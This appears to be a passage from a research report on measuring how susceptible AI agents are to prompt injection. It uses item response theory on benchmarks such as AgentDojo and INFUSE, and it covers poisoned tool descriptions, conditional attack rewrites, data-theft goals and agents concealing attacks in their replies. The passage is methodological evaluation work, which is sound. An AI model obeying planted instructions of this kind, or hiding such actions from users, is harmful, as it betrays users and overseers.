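Many other combinations of δ, γ and τ would also give 60%, so the model needs restrictions. Zhang and colleagues set all three terms to zero in English. They also chose 40 anchor requests whose fitted properties differed least between English and the other languages, leaving out any that got safe replies in less than 5% or more than 95% of cases. A tight prior keeps τ close to zero for these anchors. An earlier attempt with a standard selection method, which accepts only requests without DIF in any language, found no usable anchors.

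The τ values for the other 275 requests have a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most are close to zero but lets a few be large. Without an assumption like this, the fit could raise γ for a language and lower every τ to compensate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the anchor selection on simulated data in which they knew which requests had DIF. When half of the requests had it, the results depended on the direction:

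| Direction of the simulated DIF | Share of chosen anchors with DIF |
|---|---|
| Equally often harder and easier | 4% |
| Harder in 59% of cases, as in the real estimates | 27% |
| Always harder | 60% |

Choosing anchors at random would give about 50%, so the method did worse than chance when all the DIF went in one direction. In that case, the biased requests are consistent with each other and can look like the normal ones.

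The anchors also leave one ambiguity in the equation. Adding the same number to γ for a language and to every model's δ in that language changes no prediction. The results therefore cannot show whether Swahili makes requests harder to resist or the models are all less robust in Swahili, and the priors determine how the effect is divided between γ and δ. This does not affect comparisons between models in the same language.

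#### The English reversal

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English, although earlier research had led them to expect the most failures in languages with little training data, such as Javanese and Swahili. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so they are not independent evidence, but counting each model once gives a similar proportion (6 of 16). The same pattern appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset. When each of the other nine languages replaced English as the reference language, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

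The reversal shows why δ is necessary. A single γ for each language moves every model in the same direction, so it cannot represent a language in which some models are safer than in English and others are less safe.

Another possible explanation was that models seemed safer in some languages only because they did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues suspected this only of the Grok models, so they had another language model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies. It found them in 4% of the Javanese replies and less than 2% of those in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these replies and those the provider had blocked raised Grok's unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. Even if every Javanese reply that showed incomprehension had instead been unsafe, the rate would be only about 19.5%. But the check would miss some confusion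 because it counted any refusal as a sign of understanding.

Some large values of τ came from faults in the dataset. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the requests with extreme values. One Bengali translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, and its τ was 8.2 logits. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall.

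#### Predicting a language that the model has not seen

Zhang and colleagues also hid all the results from one language and predicted them from the other nine. The predictions had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing. The other nine languages provide no evidence about the hidden language's γ, δ or τ, so this success must come mainly from θ and β. Models that are robust in some languages tend to be robust in a new one, and requests that are difficult tend to stay difficult. The result does not show that the fit can predict which language will be more dangerous, because making every request in a language harder by the same amount barely changes their order, and so barely changes the AUC.

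When the researchers instead held out a whole family of models, the simpler method of predicting each result from the average for that request in that language had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.834 for the IRT model.

### Replacing languages with domains

The same structure could describe agents in different domains. The natural place for it is the adoption step, using only runs in which the planted text reached the agent:

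P(adopts, given exposure) = σ((*s* + δ) + (*k* + γ + τ)).

Here *s* is the agent's general susceptibility and δ is its extra susceptibility in the domain. The attack's general strength is *k*, γ is the strength the domain adds to every attack, and τ is the extra strength of this particular attack in this domain. Exposure and completion would need their own domain terms, which clean runs and traces from each domain could help to estimate. An agent that is good at banking may be poor at office work, just as model rankings change between subjects on ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs reversed their order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

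Items are harder to match across domains than across languages. Zhang and colleagues could compare a request with its own translation, but summarising appointments has no exact equivalent in a banking app. Each of AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals also belongs to a single domain, although the attacks use the same wording around the goal in every domain. Researchers can therefore test whether one wording works better than another in every domain, but not whether Slack's five goals would be equally effective elsewhere.

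When each attack appears in only one domain, no statistical model can separate the effect of the domain from the strength of the attacks. Suppose an agent with *s* = 0 adopts 73% of the attacks it reads in Slack and 27% of those it reads in Workspace. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | The domains differ | The attacks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Slack: γ + *k* | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Workspace: γ + *k* | −1 + 0 | 0 − 1 |
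| Prediction for a Slack attack moved to Workspace | 27% | 73% |

Testing more agents would not separate γ from *k*, because the same sum of the two applies to every agent. Adding attacks would not help either if each new attack also appeared in only one domain. As with Bulut's models that appeared in only one scaffold, the priors determine how the sum is divided.

If agents are equally susceptible in every domain, such data still determine the sum of γ and *k*, so a researcher can say how dangerous the Slack attacks are in Slack. The data can also show that one agent loses more of its resistance than another between Workspace and Slack, but they cannot show whether the cause is Slack itself or the attacks that the benchmark uses there.

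### Crossing attacks with domains

The solution is a crossed design that uses the same attacks in every domain. The attacker's goals would have to make sense in all the domains, such as sending a fixed message to an outside address or deleting a named record. Researchers would keep the wording the same and put the attack at a similar point in the tool's result, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that planted text works best near the end. Each agent would face every attack in every domain and also do the user's tasks without an attack.

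In this invented example, the numbers are the log-odds that an exposed agent adopts the goal:

| | Slack | Workspace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Delete a record | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

Both attacks are 1.5 logits stronger in Slack, which is the domain effect. In both domains, the message attack is 0.5 logits stronger than the deletion attack. If the last Workspace figure were −2.0 instead of −1.0, the differences between domains would be 1.5 and 2.5 logits, so at least one attack would have DIF. Two attacks would not be enough to tell which one, so the design needs several attacks, including some that can reasonably serve as anchors.

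Real results suggest that these interactions are common. In *Divide and Inject*, attacks meant to remove data succeeded 73.0% of the time in GitHub and 54.0% in Slack, a gap of 19 percentage points. Averaged over all goals, the gap was only 4 points. A single domain effect would therefore mislead for at least some goals.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested 13 models in all four AgentDojo domains, placing identical attack text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the text moved. Gemini-3-Flash's average ASR was 8.8% for text in the output and 74.6% for text in the description, while GPT-4.1's was 54.9% and 6.8%.

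Exposure still differs between these two locations, even though the attack text is identical. A model receives the tool descriptions at the start of every run, but it sees a tool's output only if it calls the tool. Gemini-3-Flash's low rate for tool outputs could therefore be partly due to runs in which it never saw the attack. This cannot explain GPT-4.1's low rate for descriptions, because that model received the text in every run.

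The researchers also found that some of an agent's weaknesses carry over between domains. For each model, they used three domains to predict which location would be more dangerous in the fourth, and they were right in 40 of 52 cases (77%).

Comparing results across benchmarks creates similar confounding, because some kinds of attack appear mainly in specialised benchmarks. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user or takes effect only under a stated condition. Of the 144 possible ways to pair an answer on one property with an answer on another, 19 did not occur in any benchmark.

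They also kept the domain fixed while changing the attacks. They rewrote the attacks in 40 AgentDojo Workspace cases so that they related to the user's topic, took effect only when a condition was met, and changed the content of the agent's work rather than its choice of tools. GPT-5.6-Luna had completed all 40 user tasks and resisted all 40 original attacks. Some of the rewritten attacks succeeded, so a low ASR in Workspace does not mean that the domain itself is safe.

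AgentDojo could link its domains without a full crossing by adding three shared goals to all 97 user tasks. This would create 291 new cases, and the shared goals could serve as anchors for the existing ones. In 2024, running the full set of 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, so the new cases would have cost about $16. Writing goals and checks that are equivalent in each domain would be harder than running the new cases.

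The user's tasks would still differ between domains, so the estimated domain effect would include the effect of those tasks. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving every domain both reading tasks and tasks that require an action. If the small agent in the replication also resisted attacks while reading Slack messages, but obeyed them while sending emails in Workspace, the type of task would explain its results better than the domain.

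## Whether more capable agents are easier to attack

Several studies report that attacks succeed more often against more capable agents, and some conclude that capability itself makes agents vulnerable. The argument runs:

1. More capable agents have higher attack success rates (ASRs).
2. An agent's ASR measures its susceptibility.
3. Therefore, more capable agents are more susceptible.

If either premise is false, the argument fails, although its conclusion could still be true for another reason.

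### Results that support the claim

Inverse scaling occurs when larger or more capable models do worse at something. Debenedetti and colleagues reported it for AgentDojo in 2024, after plotting ten models' success on runs without an attack against the success rate of one generic attack. They called the result "potentially unsurprising", since weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal.

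The trend had large exceptions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed similar shares of clean tasks, but attacks succeeded about four times as often against GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the ten, also had a better balance of utility and security than GPT-4o.

Incompetence may not fully explain the lowest attack success rates either. Command-R+ completed 25.4% of clean tasks, 0.37 times GPT-4o's share. Suppose it was as susceptible as GPT-4o, but only 0.37 times as likely to reach the planted text and 0.37 times as likely to complete the attacker's goal. Its attack success rate would then be GPT-4o's 47.7% × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 6.5%. The measured rate was 1.0%, so Command-R+ was probably less susceptible too, unless the attackers' goals were much harder for it than the users' tasks.

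Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, put hostile instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. They ran eight models on 32 cases, five times each, then checked the system for signs that the attack had worked, such as new files or outgoing data. The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. They describe a "Paradox of Capability", in which a model that follows instructions carefully also follows malicious ones. They say weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because those models could not carry out a multi-step attack.

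The paper's own results don't fit this description well. It gives no separate measure of capability, and GPT-4o was probably not the most capable model in the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scores 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports about 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3 32B and QwQ 32B had the lowest ASRs, but they completed the user's task in 98.0% and 97.7% of cases, more often than any other model except GPT-4o. Qwen3 32B also fell for only 15% of attacks that ran system commands but 96% of attacks that misused files, compared with about 65% for the two Claude models. Low capability could explain the 15% only if command attacks were much harder to carry out than file attacks.

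The most recent support comes from *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, the robot study in which GPT-6 Astra's overall ASR rose with its reasoning effort. Differences in training cannot explain the rise, because the model was the same throughout. But only 11 of the 36 tasks involve prompt injection. In the others, the user asks for something harmful, either on purpose or without noticing a danger in the scene. The published percentages correspond to these counts of successful attacks:

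| Reasoning effort | User unaware of the danger | User wants harm | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12/17 | 4/8 | 10/11 |
| Medium | 13/17 | 5/8 | 9/11 |
| High | 16/17 | 7/7 | 10/11 |

The whole increase comes from the users' own requests. Prompt injection already succeeded in 10 of 11 cases at low effort, so its success rate could barely rise.

*ToolHazard* (2026) reports mixed evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest success rate on benign tasks and was also the most vulnerable model. The small Qwen3-4B was less affected, and the paper attributes this to its weaker instruction-following. However, newer and more capable generations of models generally had lower attack success rates than their predecessors.

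### Results that contradict it

The largest test found no clear relationship between capability and vulnerability to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3.

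The organisers concluded that a model's family and training affect its susceptibility to attack more than its capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA Diamond scores, but their attack success rates (ASRs) were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the ASR fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

Participants chose which models to attack, so the models did not all face the same attacks. The organisers therefore reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, except that they did not run attacks requiring images on models that could not process them. These attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because some of the attacks were originally aimed at the older one. But there were at most 369 of these, and even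 if all of them had worked again, excluding them would only lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to about 36%.

In INFUSE, the command-line benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and attack success rate (ASR) among OpenAI's models. The ASR was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano also completed fewer clean tasks than GPT-5, which fits the claim that more capable models are easier to attack. But GPT-5.4 completed as many as GPT-5 with less than half its ASR. Among open models, the larger model had the lower ASR in the Llama and Gemma families but the higher ASR in the Qwen2.5 family.

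*V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared successive generations of coding agents using only the combinations of task and software that both models could handle. This shared-task method, described earlier, makes it less likely that an attack failed because the agent was incompetent. Attacks compromised Claude Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.8 in 227 combinations, and Opus 4.8 but not Opus 4.6 in only seven. For Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the corresponding counts were 310 and five. According to the paper, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of training.

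### What the attack success rates count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the product of exposure, adoption and completion. The second premise, that ASR measures susceptibility, therefore holds for a study only if its researchers kept exposure and completion constant or measured them separately.

| Study | Did the agent see the attack? | Attempts counted separately? | Clean success measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
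| Debenedetti and colleagues | Not recorded in the scores | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, in the tool descriptions | No | No |
| *When Coding Agents Get Arms* | The user's task required reading it | Partly | No |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Yes, in a prepared transcript | Partly | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Logged, but the ASR covers all runs | Yes | Yes |

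AgentDojo's inverse scaling therefore means that more capable agents tended to complete more of the attackers' tasks. Its runs without attacks show which agents were weak at ordinary tasks, but its scores don't measure how often each agent tried to follow an attacker's instructions. The tool-poisoning tests exposed every agent equally to attacks, but their results count an agent that tried to carry out an attack and failed the same as one that ignored it.

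The robot study labels each run a success, a refusal or a failed attempt. No model refused anything, so every run that did not end in harm was labelled a failed attempt. But an agent that ignored a planted email and finished the user's job would fit none of the three labels. The one or two unsuccessful injection runs in each setting could therefore reflect either a lack of skill or resistance to the attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) has a better scheme for separating the two. It reports the share of the attacker's steps that the agent attempted alongside the share that it achieved, and it excludes two tasks that the agent rarely or never completed without an attack.

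The competition comes closer to measuring susceptibility. The organisers put each attack at the end of a conversation already under way, and the harmful action was closely related to the agent's current work, so the agent needed little skill to find the attack or carry it out. But most attacks counted as successes only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. The published rates suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 2%. That is an eightfold difference, compared with a seventeenfold difference in attack success rate. Opus was still much less susceptible, but part of its lead in attack success rate came from replies that revealed the attack.

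INFUSE allows the most direct test because Nguyen and colleagues scored every run in two ways. A judge model counted an attack if the agent acted even partially on the planted instruction, which is close to this report's definition of adoption. Automatic checks counted only concrete results, such as stolen files or altered passwords. The small Llama-3.2-3B acted on slightly more attacks than GPT-5 (29.9% against 26.3%), but far fewer attacks on it produced concrete results (16.2% against 25.8%).

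The pattern also holds across all 18 models with clean runs. Clean success correlates at 0.46 with the rate of concrete results but at only 0.07 with the rate of acting on attacks. More competent agents in this benchmark tended to complete more harmful actions without acting on more attacks. Both rates include runs where the agent never saw the attack, so if more competent agents also read more of the planted text, they may have been less susceptible.

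This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just 18 models and both scores have errors. The automatic checks sometimes flagged actions that an agent would have taken anyway, and competent agents may take more of these. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that human reviewers had labelled as compromised, in a sample that deliberately included difficult cases.

### Whether following instructions well makes agents susceptible

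One argument for the "Paradox of Capability" does not depend on ASR. Developers make agents more useful by training them to follow instructions, and the text an attacker plants is also an instruction. An agent that can barely follow its user should also barely follow an attacker, which may be why Command-R+ and Qwen3-4B had such low scores.

But once an agent can follow instructions reliably, it can also learn whose instructions to follow. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were equally good at their users' tasks, yet GPT-5.4 acted on half as many attacks. The newer Claude and Qwen models in *V³AST-Bench* also resisted attacks on tasks that their predecessors could also do. So capability may raise susceptibility among very weak agents, while training seems to matter more among strong ones.

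None of these comparisons changes capability alone. A newer model usually has more safety training as well as more skill, so their effects are confounded. Fitting separate traits for competence and susceptibility would give a correlation between them, but it would be confounded in the same way. Testing one model at several levels of reasoning effort is a cleaner design, if the attacks don't already succeed nearly every time.

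### Safetywashing and what followed it

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked an earlier version of this question about safety benchmarks in general, namely whether higher scores reflected safer models or only more capable ones. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the main dimension along which the models differed on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then scored the models on safety benchmarks, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how these scores rank-correlated with capability.

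About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting such gains as progress in safety. Resistance to attack gave mixed results, depending on the kind of attack:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (misleading reasoning questions) | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE (typos, paraphrases and added sentences) | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
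| Jailbreaks optimised by a search algorithm | −0.28 |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −0.43 |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. The negative correlations mean that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. This result resembles AgentDojo's inverse scaling and has the same weakness. A less capable model may look safe because its harmful answers are useless. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. That correlation would reveal a possible confound, but not how much of the score comes from competence.

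Wang and colleagues extended the question to agents by rerunning four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated with MMLU scores at only 0.16. The link between safety and capability can therefore depend on which score researchers choose from the same benchmark.

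The same study also found that correlations from small samples can be misleading. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of compliance with harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The evidence for inverse scaling may be unreliable for the same reason, since AgentDojo's trend rests on ten models and the tool-poisoning result on eight.

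Their InjecAgent results are directly relevant to prompt injection because every model receives the planted text and the scores exclude unusable replies. Across the 18 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.29 between resistance and GPQA scores. More capable models were again slightly more resistant, but a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) studied how disturbances in general affect an agent's work, and measured the share of its clean score that each model lost. This measure keeps weak models from looking robust just because their clean scores are low. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. But on one benchmark, the losses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by a factor of more than ten, even though the two models are only one point apart on a general capability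 index.

### When completed harm is enough

A company that uses an agent may reasonably reply that it cares whether attackers succeed, not why they fail. If an agent is not capable enough to steal a file, the file is safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that safety benchmarks assess a system's potential to cause harm. By that measure, GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

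Completed harm is also the right measure for some defences. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to block functions the user's task does not need. Without these limits, 358 attacks succeeded. With them, the kernel stopped 233 of these attacks by refusing a function the attack needed, and another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the injection that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, as did 17 that had failed before, so the total fell to 52. The model had not changed, so measuring only its susceptibility would miss most of this protection.

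Separating competence from susceptibility is unnecessary when someone wants to know only how often a particular system will cause harm, and the test uses a similar model, surrounding software, tasks and attacks to those expected in use. The score must also count harm from incomplete attacks, such as when an agent copies data to an unsafe place but never sends it. Attempts to undo an attack can also matter. Liu and colleagues saw some agents carry out an attack, notice the damage and try to reverse it. Restoring a deleted file may undo the harm, but an agent cannot take back a password it has already sent.

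Separating competence from susceptibility becomes necessary when any of these conditions changes, such as when a company upgrades its model. The kernel would refuse the same forbidden calls from a more capable model, but any protection that came from the old model's incompetence would disappear. A more capable Llama-3.2-3B, for example, might complete many of the attacks that it now fails to carry out.

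## How far the estimates can be trusted

Software that fits an IRT model returns competence and susceptibility estimates for every agent, even when the results contain too little information to separate the two. To trust them, a researcher must assume that enough unrelated agents took the test, that the scores are correct, and that each attack has the same underlying strength for every agent.

### Many items, few agents

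A Stanford laboratory publishes results from Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo benchmark in the form that IRT needs. The table covers 29 agents and 1,081 items, with results for 74% of the agent-item pairs. School exams, by contrast, have thousands of pupils and far fewer questions.

Even 29 overstates the number of agents, because the rows contain only 22 distinct models from five developers, none of them from 2026. GPT-4o appears five times, once without a defence and once with each of four defences. The table mixes clean and attacked runs without explaining what counts as correct under attack. "Correct" cannot just mean that the attack failed, because attacks almost never succeeded against Command-R+, yet it has the lowest score, 16%.

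The empty cells are probably not random either. *agentdojo inspect*, an entry in a US government data catalogue, describes new Workspace goals about mass data theft that later became part of AgentDojo. If 25 of the 29 agents never faced the eight added goals, the table would be 74% full, which matches the actual figure. The estimated strength of the newer attacks would then depend on only four agents. Stanford AIMS Lab reports a similar pattern in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark where older models attempted 713 or 880 problems and newer ones 1,055. IRT can still compare groups that attempted different items, but only through the items that both groups attempted.

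Testing few agents mainly makes the estimates for items, including attack strength, less reliable. The table below shows the best case, in which researchers already know every agent's susceptibility and each agent has an even chance of adopting the attack.

| Agents that read the attack | 95% margin of error for its strength |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.12 logits |
| 29 | ±0.73 logits |
| 11 | ±1.18 logits |

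If a quarter of the results were missing and agents read the planted text in half of the others, about 11 of the 29 agents would be left for estimating a typical attack. The margin of error would then be 1.18 logits, so an attack with an estimated 50% chance of adoption could have a true chance anywhere from 24% to 76%. Running the same agents again would not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's own results but do not add another independent test-taker.

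Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested what goes wrong in such conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using three common IRT models. They then tried to recover the true values with four estimation tools:

- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the possible abilities
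- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of plausible values
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- an estimator based on a neural network

The classical tools could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The tools that could handle such benchmarks sometimes estimated item properties and rankings unreliably when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. AI models' abilities often cluster instead. Susceptibility may be especially clustered, since some developers train their models against prompt injection much more than others do.

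A small sample can still be enough if researchers choose it well. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranked models by general capability, divided the ranking into intervals to get a varied sample, and found that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. But that study only needed models that varied in capability. To separate competence from susceptibility, the sample should also include capable agents that are easy to attack and weak agents that are hard to attack.

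### Why a second trait needs more data

A two-trait model estimates two scores for each agent, and how much each result depends on each trait, from no more results than a one-trait model would have. Susceptibility usually has the least data because only runs that exposed the agent to an attack count towards it.

When two traits are closely related, a small sample can make them look like one. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) studied this problem in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, using 29 language models, the same number as in the AgentDojo table. The models answered 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. The researchers then simulated 29 models whose answers depended on two abilities, each covering one group of subjects, and counted how often statistical tests detected that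 there were two. The table gives the results for their most sensitive test.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Simulations in which the test detected two |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (really one ability) | 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 97% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the other three tests detected the second ability in only 21% to 55% of simulations. On the real answers, three of the four tests detected nothing beyond what a single ability would produce. On the fourth, model rankings varied more between subjects than they did in 99% of the one-ability simulations.

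The estimates were also unstable. The estimated item difficulties changed when the fitting procedure started from different values, and 14% to 26% of items had discriminations so high that the researchers capped them at 5. They could not use standard confirmatory factor analysis because the correlations among the items did not form a usable matrix.

The number of agents tested also limits how precisely researchers can estimate the correlation between competence and susceptibility. Suppose they measured both traits perfectly in 29 independent agents and found no correlation. The true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.37. Adding test items would not narrow this range, but testing 1,000 agents would reduce it to about ±0.06.

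### Related models as test-takers

All five GPT-4o rows in the AgentDojo table use the same underlying model. If GPT-4o has trouble with a particular email, the same weakness can appear five times, and an IRT model will treat it as five independent pieces of evidence that the email is hard. Different models from one developer may share weaknesses too, because they often have similar training data and methods.

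A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If *n* agents come in families of size *m*, and the trait correlates at ρ within a family, then for estimating an average they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 29 agents in five equal families and ρ = 0.5, this is between eight and nine.

Large leaderboards have the same problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but they came from only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and 50 combinations of family and size. The paper treats this as harmless for estimating question difficulty, and the difficulties estimated from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.992. However, random halves contain many of the same families, so their agreement does not show that the same questions would be hard for a new family.

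Evidence conflicts on how much model family affects the similarity of errors once a statistical model accounts for item difficulty. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a one-trait statistical model and compared the errors that remained. Of 276 pairs of language models, the two with the most similar remaining errors were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 models on numerical estimation, found strongly correlated errors across all models and no clear difference for models from the same family.

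When all models make the same error, the question may just be hard, and IRT can represent this as item difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that models seemed much less alike once its statistical model included item difficulty. Errors shared only within a model family are the greater problem because a single difficulty value for all models cannot represent them. Such errors may be common in security tests, since the organisers of the public attack competition described earlier found that a model's family and training affected its susceptibility more than its capability did.

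One check is to refit the model several times, leaving out a different developer's agents each time. If an attack's estimated strength changes a lot when one developer is left out, the estimate partly reflects that developer's agents.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Adding agents does not help if the scores are wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. This probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker has, and what resources and information the attacker can use. They give two conditions that together justify comparing ASRs:

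- Conceptual coherence: it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities.
- Measurement validity: each ASR accurately measures its underlying probability.

A judge can break the condition of measurement validity by making different mistakes on different agents. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. The expected measured rate is

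ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed equally often against two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge counts (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
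| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

If these rates were for adoption, a Rasch model would estimate B to be about 0.57 logits more susceptible than A, although they are equally susceptible. More runs would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting the error. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this error a failure of measurement invariance, because the same behaviour gets different scores in different systems.

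Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured success rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false.

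For agents, the problem is worst at the adoption step, where scoring depends on interpreting the agent's behaviour. The scores most informative about susceptibility are therefore also the most likely to be wrong. For example, the judge in the INFUSE tests missed some compromised runs. If it was more likely to miss them when a competent agent did the attacker's task as well as the user's, the results would hide a real link between competence and susceptibility.

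Researchers can correct the ASR if they know the judge's error rates:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The error rates have to come from runs that humans have also labelled, with a separate sample for each agent. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these rates separately for each system and attack method.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes another method, prediction-powered inference. A judge scores all the runs, and humans score a random sample of them. The researcher then adjusts the judge's overall ASR by the average difference between the judge's and humans' scores in the sample. For example, if the judge's overall ASR is 60% and it counts 60 successes in a sample of 100 where humans count 50, the corrected ASR is 50%.

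A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other things, whether a judge's scores stay stable when the wording of its prompt varies. A judge could pass that test and still make the same mistake about one agent every time.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Some studies try each attack several times and record a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

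1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is a different quantity from the success rate of a single attempt, so comparing the two breaks the condition of conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method drew 392 replies for each request, and the second drew one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, drawing 50 highly random replies to each. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests.

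Repeated attempts also change how competence affects the score. Suppose agent C adopts every attack but completes the attacker's goal only 10% of the time, while agent D always adopts and completes the same tenth of the attacks and ignores the rest.

| | One attempt | Best of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C (susceptible but clumsy) | 10% | 65% |
| Agent D (mostly resistant) | 10% | 10% |

C's clumsiness protects it from a single attempt but much less from ten. Best-of-*K* scoring may be a better guide to the danger from a persistent attacker, but it cannot replace the single-attempt rate in an IRT model, because the gap between two agents in logits changes with *K*. For example, agents with single-attempt rates of 1% and 2% are 0.70 logits apart, but their best-of-100 rates of 63% and 87% are 1.33 logits apart.

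Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 2% of failed attempts for successes, and these errors are independent, it will record at least one false success in 64% of cases with 50 failed attempts. Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing the result of every attempt, so that readers can calculate either rate.

### Attackers who adapt

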